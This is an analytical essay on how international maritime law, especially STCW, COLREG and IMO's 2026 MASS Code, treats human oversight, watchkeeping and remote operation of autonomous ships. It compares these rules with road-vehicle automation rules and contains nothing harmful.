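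Under Rule 2, owners, masters and crews remain answerable for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. Some of that practice is judgement, which a trained mariner can exercise ashore. An operator who sees fishing boats bunching ahead can slow the ship early, as an officer on the bridge would. Other precautions, such as posting an extra lookout at the bow in fog, need people on board. Shore operators also have little settled practice yet that a court could use as a standard. An owner with no crew to post at the bow would probably have to show what had replaced them, perhaps a thermal camera and a lower speed.

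### Physically present on the bridge

Regulation VIII/2 of STCW is much more specific. It requires officers in charge of navigation to be "physically present on the navigating bridge or in a directly associated location", such as the chartroom or bridge control room, throughout their watch. Engineers must be available and on call, but they need to be physically present in the machinery space only when required.

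The rule is presumably meant to ensure that an officer can see what is happening, hear the alarms and reach the controls at once. A good shore centre might provide all of that. But the regulation specifies a place as well as a purpose, and the word "physically" seems meant to exclude other kinds of presence. Both examples are rooms on the ship, a few steps from the helm. An office in Ålesund can do the work of a bridge, but it is not next to one. The functional reading is weakest here because it has to contradict the wording rather than fill a gap in it.

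Stones mentions that a "virtual bridge" ashore might meet the presence requirement, but prefers a simpler argument based on a literal reading of STCW. The convention applies to seafarers serving on board seagoing ships, so if nobody is on board, neither the convention nor its presence requirement applies. Carey likewise concludes that at first sight STCW would not apply to such a ship.

A drawback of this argument is that if STCW does not apply to the people ashore, it does not require them to have training, certificates or rest. Stones therefore suggests using parts of STCW as a model for shore centres, including certificates of competency and, at first, experience at sea.

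It also fails as soon as a few people are aboard. MarineLink reported in June 2023 that an IMO working group had agreed that STCW applies to any seafarers on an autonomous ship, and had treated masters and operators ashore as a separate case. On the ore carrier whose designers want an empty bridge on the open ocean, the officers would be asleep or busy elsewhere aboard. STCW would plainly apply to them, and the regulation would require one of them to be on the bridge. The legal argument for leaving the bridge empty would be stronger if nobody were aboard, even though there would then be no officer to wake. The Norwegian plan to move navigators ashore before captains would face a similar difficulty on any ship within the convention's scope.

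STCW regulation I/13 allows a flag State to authorise trials of automated or integrated systems for a limited period if the systems provide at least the same degree of safety. Trial voyages can rely on this, but the regulation also supports the literal reading, since special permission would hardly be needed if the ordinary rules already allowed such trials. Ships that stay in inland or sheltered waters are outside STCW, which may include ferries and cargo ships that only cross a fjord. COLREG still applies to them in any waters that seagoing vessels can reach.

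### What IMO's own review found

IMO faced the same questions in its regulatory scoping exercise, for which it had drawn up its four degrees of autonomy. Its Maritime Safety Committee finished the exercise in May 2021. For each degree, member states assessed whether each provision of the safety treaties applied to autonomous ships, and whether it prevented them from operating, needed clarification or required no action. They then considered whether the best remedy was an interpretation or equivalent arrangement, an amendment, or a new instrument.

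The review did not adopt a single interpretation for every issue. It found that the most pressing problems affected several treaties, beginning with the meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person" on a remotely controlled or autonomous ship. Governments also had to decide what a remote control centre must be able to do, and whether a remote operator is a seafarer. Other gaps concerned watchkeeping, search and rescue, alarms that sound on the bridge, and manual jobs such as firefighting and securing cargo.

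The committee preferred to deal with these problems together in a new goal-based instrument rather than amend each treaty separately. That instrument became the MASS Code, which sets out what a ship must achieve but not how it must do so. The exercise did not cover UNCLOS because UNCLOS is not an IMO treaty, so IMO could not have amended article 94 or 98 even if it had found them unworkable.

### The shore centre as part of the bridge

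The Code addresses the STCW problem in two paragraphs. Under paragraph 14.1.2, a flag State may consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for roles in a remote operations centre. Under paragraph 14.1.3, it may consider the centre "a directly associated location to the navigational bridge" or part of the machinery space, so that the watchkeeping provisions may also apply to remote operators.

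The second paragraph uses wording from regulation VIII/2. If the shore centre counts as a directly associated location, an officer there is where STCW requires the officer to be. The paragraph also applies the watchkeeping rules to shore staff, which deals with the main weakness of Stones's argument. A later provision of the Code expressly allows remote operators to keep a safe watch from the centre without being on board.

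Both paragraphs are permissive, so one flag State can apply STCW to its shore staff and treat their office as an extension of the bridge, while another can do neither. *Maritime Safety at the IMO*, from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, describes the position on training and watchkeeping standards as a decision "for the present".

At least one government objected that even this went too far, at the May 2026 session of IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, when the two paragraphs were still drafts. The delegation, which is not named in the record, wanted them to leave mandatory requirements such as bridge watchkeeping unchanged, though it accepted that interpretations might differ. It also argued that there was still too little experience of how remote operations centres perform to decide whether one could count as directly associated with the bridge. It wanted IMO to assess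 this carefully during the experience-building phase, the period after adoption when governments are to collect evidence from ships that use the Code.

The committee sent the matter to its working group, which reaffirmed both paragraphs, and then adopted the Code. To answer the objection, the committee would have needed experience of operating shore centres across many ships, routes and years, which it did not have. Japan had reported on trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres, and Russia on autonomous ships under its flag. The committee passed both papers on for the experience-building phase.

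The objection seems right about the evidence. Whether an officer ashore can do what an officer on the bridge does is partly a factual question, and a few supervised trials cannot answer it for every ship and route. But a flag State that refused all shore watches until the evidence was complete would have trouble collecting it. The committee's compromise is to start with general provisions in the voluntary Code, add guidance during the experience-building phase, and set mandatory standards for training, certification and watchkeeping later. The group ran out of time to discuss how that phase should work, so the committee invited proposals for its next session, in December 2026.

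### Why the Code cannot override a treaty

The draft Code can recommend an interpretation of STCW, but it cannot change the convention's words. *From National Rules to Global Norms* therefore overstates the Code's effect when it describes the Code as resolving the ambiguity about presence by accepting a master's oversight from shore as functionally equivalent.

If paragraph 14.1.3 of the Code conflicts with regulation VIII/2, the regulation prevails. The regulation is part of a treaty, which binds the states that have agreed to it and can be changed only through the procedure they agreed on. The Code is voluntary, and the committee resolution that adopted it only invites governments to give effect to it. Under the Code's own terms, both the Code and the use of autonomous ships must conform to international law, including UNCLOS.

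The Code could still influence how people read the treaties. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters of a treaty take into account later agreement among its parties about its meaning, and consistent practice that shows such agreement. A government defending its shore watches could cite the Code's adoption and the working group's decision to keep the two paragraphs. An opponent could reply that "may be considered" is a weak basis for claiming agreement, particularly when a delegation had recorded its doubts. If many flag States certify shore centres over the next few years and few other States object, the functional reading will become easier to defend.

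The Code also does not automatically become part of a flag State's duties under UNCLOS. Article 94 requires states to conform to "generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices". Leite Neves da Luz warns against equating a voluntary code with these, but expects the Code to serve as a common framework for judging whether command from shore preserves the substance of existing duties.

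In the meantime, a flag State has to find its legal basis in the treaties themselves, for example in an exemption or equivalent arrangement under SOLAS. Under the Code, the ship's certificate should come with a record that includes a regulatory gap analysis, and the relevant SOLAS certificates should list any SOLAS exemptions or equivalents that result from applying the Code. An inspector in a foreign port could then see which rules the flag State considers satisfied, and how.

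A mandatory code would help, but it may not come soon. IMO plans to adopt it in 2030 so that it can enter into force in 2032, but several delegations at the May 2026 session called that timetable unrealistic and suggested entry into force in 2036. A code made binding through SOLAS would also not by itself change the presence rule in STCW or the lookout rule in COLREG.

### What a coastal or port State may refuse

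A flag State's approval does not oblige other countries to accept the arrangement. The resolution that adopted the Code urges governments to facilitate the safe operation of autonomous ships, but only if they are satisfied that the ships comply with the Code and with any additional measures needed for safety in their own jurisdictions. At the May 2026 session, one State reiterated its right to regulate the entry of such ships into its waters.

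That right is strongest in port. A State has sovereignty over its ports and other internal waters, so unless it has promised otherwise it can require a master aboard or turn uncrewed ships away. Carey notes that compulsory pilotage laws differ between countries and even between ports, and that some ports might therefore not let an autonomous ship berth. A port State can also inspect visiting ships under STCW and detain one that is dangerous. The convention's list of deficiencies includes watch arrangements that do not meet the flag State's requirements for the ship. The flag State's approval of a shore watch therefore gives the owner some protection during an inspection, but no right to enter the port.

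A coastal State has less power over ships that are only passing through its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coastal baseline. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage there, as long as they do not threaten the State's peace, good order or security. Under UNCLOS, the coastal State may not impose its own rules on the design, construction, manning or equipment of these ships, unless the rules give effect to generally accepted international standards. It therefore could not require passing ships to have someone aboard on its own authority, but it could argue that the presence rule in STCW is a generally accepted standard and that a ship with nobody aboard violates it. The coastal State and the flag State would then be in dispute over whether the rule should be read literally or functionally for a particular ship.

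Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, identifies another possible ground for refusal. An autonomous ship's sensors might gather information that threatens the coastal State's security, or its systems might interfere with communications ashore. Friedman suggests that either could make the passage no longer innocent, even if it was unintentional. This is difficult to reconcile with UNCLOS, because its list of prohibited activities covers acts "aimed at" collecting such information or interfering with communications. A navigation camera that happens to film a naval base is not obviously aimed at collecting such information. The coastal State might still suspect that it is, and if the ship is uncrewed, there is no officer aboard to question.

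On the high seas, other states can do little about a shore watch that they consider unlawful. If they have clear grounds to believe that the flag state is not exercising proper control, they can report the facts to that state, which must then investigate.

Domestic voyages avoid most of these disputes because the flag State, the coastal State and the port State are all the same country. The Norwegian and Japanese ships that have gone furthest with autonomous navigation sail between ports in their own countries.

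### A national law that already allows it

The United Kingdom has rules for shore watches on small vessels. Its Workboat Code Edition 3, in force since December 2023, covers workboats under 24 metres, including remotely operated vessels with nobody aboard. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the British shipping regulator, explains the staffing rules in *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators*. Under this guidance, the owner or operator should assign enough remote operators to perform watchkeeping duties for the whole voyage, as the Code requires. There must also be enough competent and experienced people to respond to emergencies.

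Britain has thus kept the duty to maintain a watch but changed where the watchkeeper may sit, and it has begun to define who qualifies. The MCA's *RO Certification Framework* sets minimum requirements that people should meet before they train in remote operations or keep a watch from a remote operations centre, and describes a route to an MCA-recognised certificate of proficiency. This addresses the gap there would be if STCW did not apply to shore staff. Carey had raised a longer-term worry that, if operators have to be experienced master mariners, there will be fewer to hire as fewer people go to sea. The MASS Code partly eases this by letting flag States count remote operating experience as sea service when operators renew their certificates.

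For work outside UK waters, the MCA tells the owner or operator of one of these vessels to coordinate with the coastal State's maritime authority on local requirements for qualifications and competence. Someone whom Britain considers fit to keep the watch may therefore need to satisfy a second government before the vessel starts work there.

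## What does the 2026 code for autonomous ships require of the human?

British rules for small workboats specify who may keep a watch from shore. The MASS Code is the nearest equivalent for large cargo ships. It describes in some detail what the people in charge of an autonomous ship should be able to know and do, but gives almost no figures for how quickly they should act or how closely they should watch.

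The Code, in effect since 1 July 2026, is voluntary, and its provisions use "should" where a binding convention would use "shall". IMO's Maritime Safety Committee wrote it for cargo ships that fall under chapter I of SOLAS, which generally means ships on international voyages. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage, although the committee invited governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft or warships. A ship's technology must support or replace work that the crew would otherwise do, so extra automation alone does not bring a ship within the Code. Even then, the Code applies only if the flag State considers that complying with other rules would be impracticable or insufficient.

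The Code is voluntary, but the flag State should issue a certificate under it only after a survey has confirmed that the ship complies.

IMO (2026) expects to start work in 2028 on the binding version planned for 2032, and to adopt it by 1 July 2030 together with a new chapter of SOLAS. In *IMO MSC 111* (2026), DNV, a classification society that inspects and certifies ships, describes 2032 as the earliest possible date. According to IACS (2026), the association of classification societies, the committee was aiming in May 2024 to adopt the voluntary Code at its 2025 session. It adopted the Code a year later than planned but kept the 2032 date, which leaves a year less to try the Code out on working ships.

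### What the people in charge must be able to do

One of the Code's objectives, in paragraph 1.3.5, is to "require human oversight and control" while ensuring that operators and autonomous systems work together effectively. Paragraph 8.7.1 specifies that the crew aboard and the remote operators who manage the ship should be able to understand and interpret the system's output, supervise the system and verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it "if required".

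In the encounter with the ferry, an operator would need to see that the system has identified a vessel under way and plans to turn to starboard, judge whether that is right, and have a way to stop the turn. But the paragraph covers what the operator can do, so an owner could satisfy it with an excellent control room even if the operator never looked at what the system was doing. The duty to look comes from chapter 14, which says the ship should have "an appropriate and effective watch".

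Other chapters describe the equipment that makes oversight possible. Under paragraph 10.7, software should give operators accurate, timely and unambiguous information. It should also have indicators of what it is doing, so that operators can check its behaviour "at any time during operations". A display might show that the system has detected the ferry, planned a turn and begun it, and the operator could compare each step with the radar. The software should also let operators take over within a time that "minimizes risk and disruption to ongoing operations", and confirm that it has received their commands.

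Alerts should help operators find the problem quickly. Paragraph 13.3 calls for no more than one alert per situation where practicable, and as few high-priority alerts as possible. If the radar, the camera and the collision-avoidance software each sounded an alarm about the same ferry, the operator would have to work out whether the alarms were about the same danger. Each alert should explain the consequences well enough for the operator to choose a response, and its sound should direct the operator to the screen for the relevant function. An alert should also sound when a critical system is about to leave its operational design domain, as well as when it has left. The designer decides how far ahead the alert should sound.

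Remote operators need some information that an officer on a bridge can take for granted. Under paragraph 18.2.4, they should know whether the data link is working, which systems they can control, where control lies, and when conditions on the ship or in the centre have moved outside the operational envelope. They should also be able to take every decision that safe remote operation requires, including those that help people abandon the ship. Only one place should have control at a time, and both the ship and the centre should display which one it is, because a sailor on the bridge and an operator ashore could otherwise each assume that the other was controlling the ferry.

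An owner should not assign remote operators a task they cannot do safely from shore, or one that the flag State has decided someone must do aboard. The second restriction lets a cautious flag State keep people on the ship for particular jobs without rejecting remote operation as a whole.

### One master at a time

Whatever the mode of operation, a human master should be responsible for the ship and have the means to intervene when necessary. This rule is older than most of the code. IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session* (2023) records that delegates from three of its committees agreed on it in April 2023. They also agreed that the master might not need to be aboard, depending on the ship's technology.

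The adopted Code is stricter about where the master may be. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but if there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be aboard too. An owner therefore cannot keep a few deckhands on the ship and move only the captain ashore. The Norwegian project hopes to move engineers ashore first, then navigators and then captains. Under the Code, it could follow that order only if the captain left with the last of the crew. The reason given is the safety of personnel and operations, and in a fire the people aboard would benefit from having someone with full authority beside them.

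Taken literally, though, the word "persons" covers too many people. It includes a harbour pilot who boards an uncrewed ship, a technician who comes to repair a pump, and someone the ship has just rescued from the water. Yet the rescue chapter provides for survivors to contact the remote operations centre, which would hardly be necessary if the master had to be on board with them. The sensible interpretation is that the rule applies to people who work on the ship during the voyage, but a flag State would have to adopt that interpretation itself.

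Masters also have to sleep, so on a conventional ship an officer keeps the watch at night and calls the master if necessary. The Code allows remote operators to keep watches, but only the master may approve the voyage plan, and the master should also receive alerts "at all times". A working group discussed whether the master could delegate tasks and duties. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), the committee then agreed that the Code did not need separate provisions on delegation "at this stage".

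An owner could instead change masters with each shift, since the Code allows several masters on one voyage as long as only one is responsible at any time. A five-day voyage would have 15 eight-hour shifts and 14 handovers. Each incoming master should have enough time to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre before taking responsibility. Shift work would ensure that the master is awake, but a detail about a faulty radar, for example, could get lost at any of the 14 handovers.

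### A change of course, step by step

The difference between approving a voyage and supervising it is clearer when the ship leaves its planned track. For example, an uncrewed cargo ship might be travelling along a fjord at 12 knots, with its master and a remote operator ashore. The master checked and approved the voyage plan before departure, as paragraph 16.4.1 provides. The navigation system should follow the route within predefined limits, in this example a quarter of a nautical mile (about 460 metres) on either side.

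When the ferry appears, the system turns the ship 30 degrees to starboard and holds that course for four minutes. The ship covers 0.8 nautical miles and ends up 0.4 nautical miles off its track, which is outside the limits. Under paragraph 16.4.4, the system should alert the master if circumstances make it necessary to deviate from the plan, but it does not have to wait for an answer. If the limits had been half a nautical mile, the same turn would have counted as following the route, and the master might have received no alert.

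Once the ferry has passed, the system finds that a dredger is blocking the channel ahead and works out a route round the other side of an island. The new route changes the plan itself, so the master has to approve it before the system can use it. If the master does not answer, the ship has to slow down, hold its position or find some other safe way to wait.

| What the system is about to do | What the people ashore do |
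|---|---|
| Begin the voyage | The master checks and approves the plan first |
| Turn for the ferry within the plan's limits | The operator supervises and can override |
| Turn for the ferry beyond those limits | The master receives an alert and can intervene |
| Take a different channel | The master approves the new plan first |
| Enter a predefined fallback state | The operator receives an alert and can take control |

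Much of the master's control over the voyage therefore comes from setting the limits beforehand. If they are narrow, a ship in busy waters would alert the master at nearly every avoiding turn, which conflicts with the aim of minimizing alerts. But a ship with very wide limits could go far off its route without alerting the master. The Code also does not define when a deviation becomes a modification. If a ship makes six avoiding turns in a row and finishes in the next channel, it has in effect taken a new route that nobody approved. To deal with this, an owner could require approval before the ship crosses a line that the master has drawn on the chart.

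The operator can override the turn at any point, from any place that can control the ship's navigation. Under paragraph 16.5, the override should give control immediately. But by then the ship is already swinging to starboard, with a ferry perhaps a mile away, and the operator may still be working out why the system turned. The "ample time" for gaining situational awareness under paragraph 8.7.4 is available only if something prompts the operator early enough. A system that has misclassified the ferry as a moored barge will not issue an alert, so the operator has only the time left after noticing the mistake.

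### No figure for "ample time"

The MASS Code gives no figure for how long an operator may take to assume control, though it gives one for keeping data, which owners should store for at least 30 days. IMO also sets figures for equipment. At the session that adopted the Code, the committee adopted a standard under which a new kind of ship's radio should be working within two minutes of being switched on. It also recommended testing lifeboat release gear at six times its maximum working load.

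The code says crew and remote operators should have "ample time" and enough information to establish situational awareness, take responsibility and control the ship's functions in line with its concept of operations, the document in which the owner describes how the ship will work. It doesn't give a number for ample time, so each owner and flag State decides how long that is. One owner might allow operators 30 seconds to respond and another five minutes. At 12 knots, the first ship would travel about 185 metres in that time and the second one nautical mile. Both could comply if their flag States agreed that the time was ample. COLREG also uses "in ample time" without a number, but there it describes when a ship should manoeuvre, which other ships can observe, while nobody outside the control room can see how long an operator needs to understand a screen.

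Similarly, the Code sets no maximum signal delay. Connectivity should be adequate for safe operation, taking into account delay and other factors. The record that accompanies a shore centre's certificate has a space for describing the performance the flag State has accepted, so a figure for delay may exist for every ship.

The Code includes no measure of attentiveness. Under paragraph 14.3, owners should design watchkeeping duties "to maintain operational attentiveness", but the Code does not limit how long someone may watch a quiet screen or call for a test of whether operators notice a fault after three uneventful hours. It refers to the STCW rest rules, which include a minimum of ten hours in any 24. These rules help prevent fatigue, but a well-rested operator can still stop paying attention.

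### May a ship sail with nobody watching?

Paragraph 8.7.2 comes closest to ruling this out. Its premise is that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", so the people responsible for managing the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, "without risk to the outcome of the task".

If "always" has its ordinary meaning, someone must be ready to take over at every moment of the voyage. A master asleep at home or an operator who has left the building is not prepared to do so. The provisions on keeping an effective watch and on sending the master alerts at all times support this interpretation.

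A person may be ready to take over without watching the screen, however. Paragraph 8.7.4 gives people time to establish situational awareness before they assume control, which they would hardly need if they had been following the ship. Under the Code, the owner should state which "agents" supervise each autonomous function. An agent is a human or software that performs or supervises an action, so one program may supervise another. In the chapter on stability, for example, either a person or an independent function may continuously supervise the system that checks whether the ship is at risk of capsizing.

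The best interpretation is that the Code requires someone to be on duty but does not require every function to be watched. An operator doing paperwork beside an alarm might satisfy paragraph 8.7.2 if the alarm always sounded early enough. For navigation, the owner would also have to persuade the flag State that this was an effective watch. COLREG, which the Code leaves fully in force, also requires a lookout at all times, so an owner could more easily leave the engines unwatched than navigation.

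The phrase "without risk to the outcome of the task" cannot be taken literally, since every handover carries some risk. For example, an operator who takes over halfway through a turn might steer too far. Elsewhere the Code aims to avoid "intolerable" risk, and a flag State will presumably apply a similar standard here. It would then have to decide how much handover risk is tolerable, and the Code does not give that figure either.

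The Code defines autonomous equipment as equipment that determines its actions without human intervention, but it also requires human oversight and control. Friedman, who worked from the draft, finds these hard to reconcile and doubts whether a completely autonomous function is possible in practice under the Code. Part of the conflict disappears if the definition describes how the machine normally works and the oversight provisions describe what people can do about it. A navigation system that turns by itself to avoid the ferry is autonomous in this sense, even if an operator was watching and could have stopped it.

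The remaining part of Friedman's objection is practical. If people must always be ready to take over, an owner must keep paying for them, however good the system becomes. The Code gives no level of reliability at which that duty ends. Friedman also asks whether a shore centre could be autonomous, with software ashore directing software on the ship. That seems unlikely under the adopted text, which defines a remote operator as a qualified person and calls for a centre to have enough qualified personnel.

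### Why the drafters left so much open

Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at the marine engineers' institute IMarEST, defends the Code's goal-based approach in the institute's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*. He thinks it sensible to leave the technical solution to designers, because autonomous vessels range from small survey craft to large remotely operated ships and the technology is changing too fast for rules built around particular solutions. At the May session, some delegations also warned against creating unintended barriers where technology and experience were still developing.

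A single figure for ample time would work badly. One minute could be far too long for a ship beside a quay, while an ore carrier alone in mid-ocean might safely give its officers 20 minutes. If IMO chose a figure that suited harbours, owners would have to keep people at the controls on empty seas, while a figure that suited the ocean would allow dangerous arrangements in port.

But this is an argument against a universal number, and IMO could have prescribed a method instead. For example, it could have adopted the test that Rødseth and colleagues proposed in 2021, which requires a ship to be able to stay safe unaided for longer than its operator needs to respond. This test would have worked for both a tug and an ore carrier, without favouring any technology.

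The defence that the Code is goal-based also fits the paragraphs on human oversight, alerts and watchkeeping less well, because they are all in the second part. IMO describes only the third part as goal-based and says the first two contain "prescriptive provisions", which a reader might expect to be more specific than "ample time".

Talbot accepts that much work lies between a requirement in the Code and an engineer's proof that a system meets it. The questions raised in the article include how a ship can tell that it is approaching the limits of the conditions it was designed for, and what evidence would show that its response is safe. Talbot regards these as the right questions for a goal-based code to leave to industry, regulators and engineers, but warns that the sector could fragment if every supplier, operator and regulator answers them separately.

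Some governments are also poorly placed to answer these questions. Delegations pointed out in May that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships effectively. A flag State without experienced specialists may have to accept an owner's claim that 30 seconds is ample, and owners who want to avoid scrutiny could register their ships there.

### The objections about people

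The Cook Islands objected that the draft gave too little attention to the human element. It asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for the many seafarers, particularly from developing countries, whose jobs might disappear. The Code covers the welfare of people who operate autonomous ships, including their fatigue and stress, but not the seafarers whom the ships replace. A safety code may be the wrong place for employment policy, but the two concerns are connected, because remote operators should have qualifications at least equal to those that STCW requires, and most people who now have them earned them at sea.

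Saudi Arabia proposed including human-automation interaction in the Code, meaning how people and automated systems work together and affect each other's performance. This subject is much closer to the Code's purpose, and the industry body Shipping Australia (2025) also recommended attention to it. The committee agreed with its working group that the experience-building phase was a more appropriate time to consider the proposal, and added it to the list of documents for that phase.

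Besides its provisions on information and alerts, the Code calls for human-centred design, which takes account of users' abilities, tasks and working environment. Remote operators should also take part in testing systems in realistic situations before the ship gets its certificates. None of these provisions explains how to keep an operator alert when the automation hardly ever fails, or how to stop the operator from trusting it too much. The committee put off the Saudi proposal, and with it detailed work on the part of supervision where a person is most likely to fail.

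There was a practical case for the delay. Some delegations thought the draft was mature and wanted to leave substantial new matters for later. Reopening the text in May could have taken another year, during which governments would have kept approving autonomous ships without a common framework. Voluntary rules are also easier to correct than binding ones. The decision does more harm if the phase meant to fill the gap starts late or produces the wrong evidence.

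### Trying the Code out on working ships

As of 5 December 2026, the experience-building phase has no agreed framework. The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The working group at that meeting has provisional instructions to develop the framework, a reporting template and specifications for a shared data store. The U.S. Coast Guard expects the committee to finalise the framework there.

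The road map divides the work into collecting data, analysing it and drafting the binding code, with several interim summaries and then a comprehensive report. South Korea proposed organising the work in three stages, modelled on the experience-building phase for IMO's convention on ships' ballast water. Japan wanted a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea asked for standardised data and strict deadlines. Some delegations did not want reporting to become too burdensome, while others insisted that the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

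Shipping Australia argues that the phase should be a stress test of the Code rather than a passive reporting exercise. A stress test would require more than a list of accidents. To define "ample time", IMO would need to know how long operators took to respond to alerts, how long they had, and how often they noticed problems that had triggered no alert. It would also need reports of uneventful voyages to calculate how often operators fail. A form that asked only whether the ship had complied with paragraph 8.7.4 would not provide these figures.

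The Code may not cover the ships with the most operating experience. These are Norwegian and Japanese vessels on domestic routes, whereas SOLAS chapter I mainly concerns international voyages. IMO can still use evidence from these ships, but a short crossing with a good data link and a crew still aboard is weak evidence of how an uncrewed ship would perform in mid-ocean.

DNV notes that IMO can adopt the binding code before the experience-building phase is complete. If reports come in slowly, the committee will have to choose in 2030 between delaying the code and making "ample time" binding without knowing how much time that means.

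## Where do road, aviation and rail law put the human?

Under the MASS Code, someone should always be able and prepared to take over a ship's autonomous functions. The rules for other kinds of transport differ. Several countries let a car drive with nobody watching it, as long as it can stop by itself and contact a person when it needs help. Airlines must still put two pilots in the cockpit, although the autopilot does most of the flying. Dozens of metro lines run with no staff aboard.

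### A driver for every moving vehicle

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which more than 80 countries have joined, rests on the same assumption as the shipping treaties. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. A moving car with nobody in it broke this rule, and a car whose driver was reading a newspaper arguably did too.

The member countries solved the problem by amending the convention. Under article 34bis, in force since July 2022, the requirement for a driver counts as met while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on operating such vehicles. The article applies only in the country whose rules the system meets, so a driverless lorry that is lawful in Germany gains no right to continue into Poland.

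According to *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary of the legal terms that different countries use, article 34bis only removes the objection that a car has no driver, and does not make the system the driver. The convention also gives drivers other duties, such as stopping and helping after an accident, and national law has to specify who takes these over when the car is empty.

Shipping has no equivalent of article 34bis, so the presence rule in STCW still applies alongside IMO's voluntary code. But states do not always wait for a treaty to be amended. The United States and Japan both allow driverless road services, although they belong only to the older Geneva convention of 1949, which also requires a driver and has no article 34bis.

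### Watching the road or waiting for a call

Most cars that can steer themselves still need a driver who watches the road. In UN rules, the systems in these cars are driver control assistance systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems support the driver without replacing them, and the driver must supervise the system and the surroundings. Only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because it can manage every situation reasonably expected in its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to operate in.

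Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that drivers can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving. Some then trust the assistance too much and pay less attention to the traffic, while others distrust it and switch it off.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the rules for automated driving systems adopted by a UN forum in June 2026 distinguish two types of feature. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user, who takes over when the car signals, while an ADSF-2 feature does not. If the fallback user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the road equivalent of a ship's fallback state.

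The UN rules require the fallback user to be inside the car, although the car industry's scale of automation allows them to be elsewhere. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, the person must also be correctly seated, able to drive, and in contact with the steering control before the system finishes switching off.

In April 2026, several governments and a road safety group proposed guidance that covers where the user is looking. According to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulation documents, the guidance divides the relevant area into zones such as the windscreen, the mirrors and the instrument display. A look at one zone may be enough, depending on the situation. A camera can check for such a glance, but a glance is poor evidence of situational awareness.

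An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. After such a system asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car by itself. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. In the terms Rødseth and colleagues used for ships, the regulation sets a minimum response deadline of ten seconds. If a driver takes 15 seconds, the car is already slowing down, so the regulation doesn't depend on every driver being ready by the deadline.

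### Approving the machine

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is mainly for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

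Both texts depend on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The manufacturer first needs an audited safety management system. It then tests the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and uses the results in the safety case. After the vehicles go on sale, it must monitor their performance and report problems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on these steps than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

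The system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, supported the rules overall but objected that the draft did not describe how to measure such a driver or show that a machine was as good. It also objected to an absolute requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because sensors can be obscured and other road users are unpredictable.

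Carmakers have an interest in standards they know they can meet, but the point about measurement is sound. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident of matching that rate, a manufacturer would need well over 200 million miles without a death, which no new model will have when it goes on sale. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from monitoring after approval.

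The missing figure resembles "ample time" in the MASS Code, but it describes the machine rather than the person. A road regulator has to decide only how good the automation must be, because no supervisor needs to respond quickly if the automation is good enough. A flag State also has to decide how quickly the supervisor must respond.

The regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, Regulation No. 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027. Individual countries can also choose not to apply it from that date.

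The global technical regulation has no direct legal effect in any country. Each country starts its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and explains in writing if it decides that it cannot, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

Even where the rules apply, approval of a vehicle does not determine who must supervise it. Article 34bis also requires compliance with national law on operation, which contains most of the rules on the person outside the car.

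### Remote staff without a definition

The UN rules refer to remote staff but hardly explain what those staff do. WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, counted 19 references to remote functions in the draft regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). WMG found that the draft defined only "remote termination", which presumably means ending automated driving from a distance. It asked the drafters to distinguish remote monitoring, assistance and intervention.

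The last amendments before the vote do not seem to have defined remote roles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists changes to numbering, cross-references, fallback requirements and data recording, but no new definitions of these roles. The working group that wrote the rules listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first version had not addressed. The group expects to produce draft amendments by January 2028 and final proposals by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its request for a second phase of work.

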